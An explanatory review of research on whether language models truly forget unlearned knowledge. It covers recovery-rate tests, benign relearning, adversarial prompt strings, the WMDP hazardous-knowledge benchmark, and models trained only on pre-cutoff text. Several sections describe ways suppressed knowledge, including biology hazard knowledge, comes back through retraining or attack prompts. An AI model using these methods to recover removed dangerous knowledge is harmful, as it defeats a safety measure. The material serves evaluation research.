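Knowing that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 gives no clue to the year a certain bridge opened. If a model can give the bridge's year only after retraining on the WHO fact, it can't have learned or deduced that year from the retraining. The year must still have been in the parameters, and retraining only undid whatever had stopped the model from giving it.

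The test wouldn't work on the invented family in Wu and colleagues' experiment, because a model could deduce some of the missing family facts from the ones it had relearned.

Deeb and Roger define removal with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the parameters of the trained model, and U(θ) the parameters after unlearning. The information is gone if

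I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Suppose the World Health Organization was equally likely to have been founded in 1948 or 1949, and developers trained models in both possible worlds. Before unlearning, a model that can give the correct year reveals which world it came from, which is one bit of information. After complete removal of the year, nobody could tell from the parameters which world a model came from. Two models may still differ because training involves chance, but not in any way that depends on the year.

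Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The facts came from four collections: the years of 20th-century events, academic questions from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays. The researchers tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

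Both accuracies are for facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. So in most cases, these methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods date from 2024, and later ones may do better.

The recovery rate also looks higher because it isn't corrected for guessing. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. But a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. Subtracting 25 points from both models' scores to correct for guessing lowers the unlearned model's recovery rate to 80%.

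Two checks support the test. In the first, the researchers took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and trained it on some of them. Its best score on the others was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so learning some of the birthdays helps little in predicting the rest. In the second, they stored the birthdays in one half of a network and changed only the other half to hide them, which ensured that the model still contained them. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

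However, when the models had learned the birthdays in fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. Accuracy must therefore also have been below 35%, which is close to the score of the model that had never seen the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

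The birthdays are the only facts in the study that are sure to be independent, which could also matter. A model that has lost the founding year of the World Health Organization still knows about the Second World War and the United Nations, so it can narrow down the date. A model can also answer many MMLU questions partly by reasoning. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from deduction, but probably not most of it, because models of this size are poor at combining stored facts without writing out the steps. RMU also had a high recovery rate on the birthdays, where deduction was impossible.

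A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't apply directly to a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide it into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

In a forum post about the study, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger argues that many skills depend on facts that could be removed, such as the syntax of a programming language. Roger expects some removed knowledge, including specialised biology, to be very hard to rediscover. A model with enough time to think could probably work out other knowledge again, such as known types of software flaw.

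A reader of the post objected that perfect removal might leave a hole shaped like the missing knowledge. After a little training on Harry Potter, for example, the model might recover everything else about the books. Roger replied that if the facts are that easy to recover, someone misusing the model might be able to recover them too. Under the study's definition, such a hole would also count as remaining information, because its shape depends on the knowledge that was removed.

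### Why harmless training brings knowledge back

Other researchers have found that unlearned knowledge can return after training on harmless text that doesn't contain it, an effect they call benign relearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment in which RMU had reduced a model's score on the biology part of WMDP to 29.9%. A small amount of training on material outside the forget set raised the score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% measured before unlearning. A developer who adapts an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

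The simplest explanation is that the model had the knowledge all along. But researchers disagree about which texts bring it back, and some texts might teach the model part of the answer.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) point to overlap between what a model should forget and what it should keep. For their benchmark, BLUR, they trained unlearned models on texts of varying relevance, none of which contained the answers to the test questions. They measured how much of the original model's answers reappeared, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the score was 0.29 before the extra training. It rose to 0.49 after training on a passage about Harry Potter and to 0.35 after text about wizards and magic, but stayed at 0.29 after meaningless filler text. The three kinds of text ranked in the same order for WMDP.

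These results are harder to interpret than those for independent facts. A passage about Harry Potter supplies names and background even if it doesn't answer the test questions, so the model may be combining new information with knowledge it had kept.

BLUR also tests prompts that combine material to be forgotten with other material. One example asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror and then asks about a kingdom in a different series of books. A model that had never read Harry Potter should still be able to answer the second question. Yet the model that had unlearned Harry Potter scored 0.14 on questions about other books when a Harry Potter question came first, down from 0.31. A separate test replaced one wrong option in general-knowledge questions with a term common in the forget set, and the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell from 61% to 50%. Unlearning apparently taught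 these models to answer less accurately when certain words appear, which points to suppression.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that sentence form matters more than subject. They noticed that BLUR's sets of text differ in size, so models had trained for longer on some than on others. When they gave every set the same amount of training and used the best score from any point in training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even the filler text restored about as much as the relevant passages.

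They then tested the two explanations against each other using TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. The models had unlearned the full names of certain authors. One set of training text covered other facts about the same authors, and a second asked for the names of different authors in similar wording. The researchers measured how alike two sentences are by

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer sentence)

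The average similarity to the unlearned questions and answers was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. The second set brought back more names than the first with all three unlearning methods tested. A model had to give the full name exactly, which it was very unlikely to do by guessing.

If the explanation is right, unlearning partly suppresses a pattern of wording, and practising that pattern undoes the suppression. This fits another of their results, that the knowledge was less likely to come back when they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning.

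In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in two-layer networks, which are simple enough for researchers to read what the parameters encode. Each network learned to recognise several combinations of true and false inputs. The researchers erased one combination, trained the network further on the others, and checked whether it could recognise the erased one again.

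After two common erasure methods, further training that excluded the erased combination still restored it in 46% and 83% of cases. Both methods had left its encoding almost unchanged. A third method trained a new network to copy the old one on everything except the erased combination. That network had a completely different encoding, and training it on the other combinations never restored the erased one.

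To find out why, Kodama and colleagues measured the share of the parameters' movement during further training that lay along the line back to the original network. A random movement of four parameters would give about 0.4 on average, but the measured shares were nearly all above 0.9. Rather than drifting at random, the network moved back towards its original encoding as it relearned the other combinations, and that encoding still included the erased combination. The researchers have yet to establish whether this also happens in large language models.

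The explanations based on sentence form and on the original encoding both assume the knowledge is still stored, and they may describe the same process at different levels. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that training an unlearned model on text similar in form to the forgotten material changes it in much the same direction as training on the forgotten material itself. Only the explanation based on overlap leaves much room for recombination, because the new text may supply some of the pieces.

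### Tests that supply the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that many tests of unlearning are unreliable because they give the model new information. They trained a model released before TOFU on some of the questions about TOFU's invented authors. The model then did significantly better on questions it hadn't trained on. It can't have remembered the answers, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had kept the knowledge.

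A prompt can also carry information. One published attack puts an automatically generated string of 100 tokens before every question. Each token is one of about 32,000, so the string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. The test has about 1,300 four-option questions, and each answer takes two bits to record. Feng and colleagues estimate that recording 55% of the answers, roughly the share the attacked model got right, would take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so in principle the string itself could hold those answers.

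That calculation shows only that there is enough room. Feng and colleagues therefore used a copy of a small Llama model, trained on the test itself, to prepare such a string. The string raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have passed on some of the answers or made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. In either case, a higher score after this kind of attack is weak evidence that an unlearned model had kept the knowledge.

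Test results also depend on the answer format. With the string from the published attack, a model scored 53.9% when picking a letter but only 26.3% when writing the answer. Further training restored most of the lost accuracy on picking letters, but not always on identifying the text of the right answer.

This criticism applies only partly to Deeb and Roger, who also used multiple-choice questions. If a model picks the right letter for a fact that it can't guess or deduce, some of the information must be in its parameters. But recognising an answer is easier than producing one, so their recovery rates may overstate how much a user could get the model to say.

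Testing in only one format can understate what a model knows as well as overstate it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning", in which a model passes the usual measures of unlearning but still gives the sensitive information in other words. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that unlearning methods that change a model's parameters generally rely on the assumption that a set of questions and answers is enough to reveal what knowledge remains.

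Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit how much information they put into a model, report that amount, and test several formats. They also suggest using a strict measure of memorisation, the adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = length of the text / length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it

If a five-token prompt is enough to produce a 20-token sentence, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 4, and the model has probably memorised most of the sentence. A high ratio after unlearning is strong evidence that the unlearning failed, unless the text is a predictable pattern such as counting. A low ratio is inconclusive, because a model can store a fact without having memorised a particular sentence about it.

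### Removing a result and asking for it again

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes testing for recombination directly by making a model unlearn a scientific result and then checking whether it can find the result again. Ablation here means removing part of a system to find out what that part did.

The model would have to lose everything in what Yang calls a "forget-closure", which includes the result itself, paraphrases, equivalent versions, supporting results that imply it, and chains of facts that lead to it. The model would keep only basic principles and permitted tools. One suggested target is a well-known method for searching text efficiently. Hidden tests would check any program the model wrote, and a proof checker would check any theorem.

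Yang presents the idea in a position paper that reports no experiment. The idea depends on unlearning methods that remove knowledge, but Deeb and Roger found that the methods of 2024 mostly hid it. A model that succeeds could therefore have recovered a hidden memory. Yang recognises this problem and would check for leaks, for traces of the result in the model's internal activity, and for knowledge that returns after a little training.

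Failure would be ambiguous too. Yang treats it as a sign that the model depends on stored fragments, but unlearning often damages related knowledge, so the model may have lost something it needed for the derivation.

The closure also has no clear endpoint. In mathematics, the target theorem follows from the axioms, so removing everything that implies it would remove the axioms too. Yang keeps the axioms and removes the intermediate results, but somebody has to decide which results count as intermediate. The last step is easy if the model keeps too many of them, but if it keeps too few, it may have to reproduce years of human mathematics in one attempt. Outside mathematics, even finding all the premises is hard.

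### Models that stop at a date

Researchers can run this kind of test without unlearning by training a model only on old text. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested giving an AI system only the knowledge available before 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If the training data contained no later text, a system that succeeded could not have recalled the theory from memory.

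*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) reports that the Machina Mirabilis project has attempted a test of this kind. The paper also suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws that a model could not have read about. If AI systems found the laws of such worlds but made no comparable discoveries about the real world, the difficulty might lie partly in physics itself. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides the reasoning behind such discoveries into four steps and tests each separately.

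*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes language models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. The largest has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936.

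In a simpler early test, reported in April 2026, date-limited models were given a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, they solved far fewer problems than similar models trained on the modern web, although larger date-limited models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, a model was shown a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

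The model can't have memorised the decoder from text written before 1931, so producing it is a real but very small case of recombination. The prompt contained the encoder, and the model apparently derived the decoder by reversing it.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913. To check for leakage of later text, they asked it and several other date-limited models about historical events. TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 20.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.6% of those after it (about seven of 1,168). For the 13-billion-parameter talkie model, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

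Those low rates are only partly reassuring, because a model that recalls few events from its training data will also recall few of the leaked ones. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes in long-running series. The library records gave the year each series began, so later volumes had passed the filter. Levine and colleagues found that their model contained knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

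Modern information can also enter a model after its main training. Developers often use a current AI model to write or judge examples of good answers, as Levine and colleagues did. After this training, an earlier version of their model wrote in the style of web lists. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words came from the historical source, apart from common function words such as "the".

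Leakage would give us reason to doubt a success, and we can learn little from a failure because the models are so weak. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and the talkie model 35.6%, where guessing gives about 25%. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. If a model can barely answer school science questions, its failure to discover general relativity is almost no evidence of what a capable model could do. Levine and colleagues planned to train much larger models, but the supply of old text is limited.

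### Problems that are newer than the model

Ordinary models have a cutoff too, so researchers can test them on work published later. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on scientific papers from before and after their cutoffs and found that the agents did worse on the newer papers. It concluded that models were good at retrieving and combining known information but couldn't yet reliably extend it to new problems.

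The comparison used only 30 papers and some estimated cutoff dates, and the newer papers may also have been harder. Its broad conclusion looks less convincing now, because later in 2026 AI models solved several open problems whose answers nobody had published. Some models also passed Tu's similar test with newly published proteins. The drop may still be informative about the particular agents and tasks in the comparison.

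Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, went further by controlling what the models learned. They trained models to propose materials with chosen properties and DNA changes with chosen effects on gene activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a target published after the model's cutoff.

The researchers expected discoveries to depend on monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 1,000 documents each state one fact, and 200 of these facts appear only once, the monofact rate is 0.2. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of the facts in further documents would then be new. A model trained on such data should give more of its probability to statements it has never seen, and discoveries have to come from among these. In simplified form, the limit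 is

expected share of discoveries ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error)

Here β is the highest probability that any plausible new statement is true, and calibration error is how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. If β is 0.5, the monofact rate is 0.2, and the errors are negligible, discoveries make up at most 10% of the model's output.

As predicted, training data with more monofacts led to more discoveries in both fields and in two model families, and greater diversity in the data did not explain the effect. A model that could only repeat its training data would have found none of the later targets. But the targets may have been close to known examples, which would place these results partway between memory and recombination.

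The theory also implies that if each plausible candidate has at most a 50% chance of being true, a model should produce, on average, at least one false candidate for every discovery. If the chance is 10%, it should produce nine.

### Problems that affect all the tests

Leakage can distort the tests in opposite directions. If a document from after the cutoff leaks into a date-limited model's training data, the model can appear to work out something it memorised. When researchers retrain an unlearned model on text that overlaps with the test questions, knowledge it has just learned can be mistaken for knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. Paraphrases make both problems harder to detect.

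Search tools can invalidate these tests, because a model with web access can look up a fact it has unlearned or a discovery made after its training cutoff. The result may show what an AI agent can do for a user, but it doesn't separate what the model stored from what it worked out.

Chance can also affect the results of these tests. Deeb and Roger tested 157 questions in each of two runs, so their results are uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points. In Kodama and colleagues' experiment, the same erasure method let knowledge return in some networks and not in others, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. A success is weaker evidence if the model had many attempts.

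Letting a model reason in writing affects the two kinds of test differently. An immediate answer is better evidence of memory, but the experiments on joining facts suggest that it is a poor test of what a model can rebuild. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied how much their models could reason and found that monofacts increased discoveries at every level of reasoning. Such a comparison would not reveal much about the date-limited models, which can do little reasoning even in writing.
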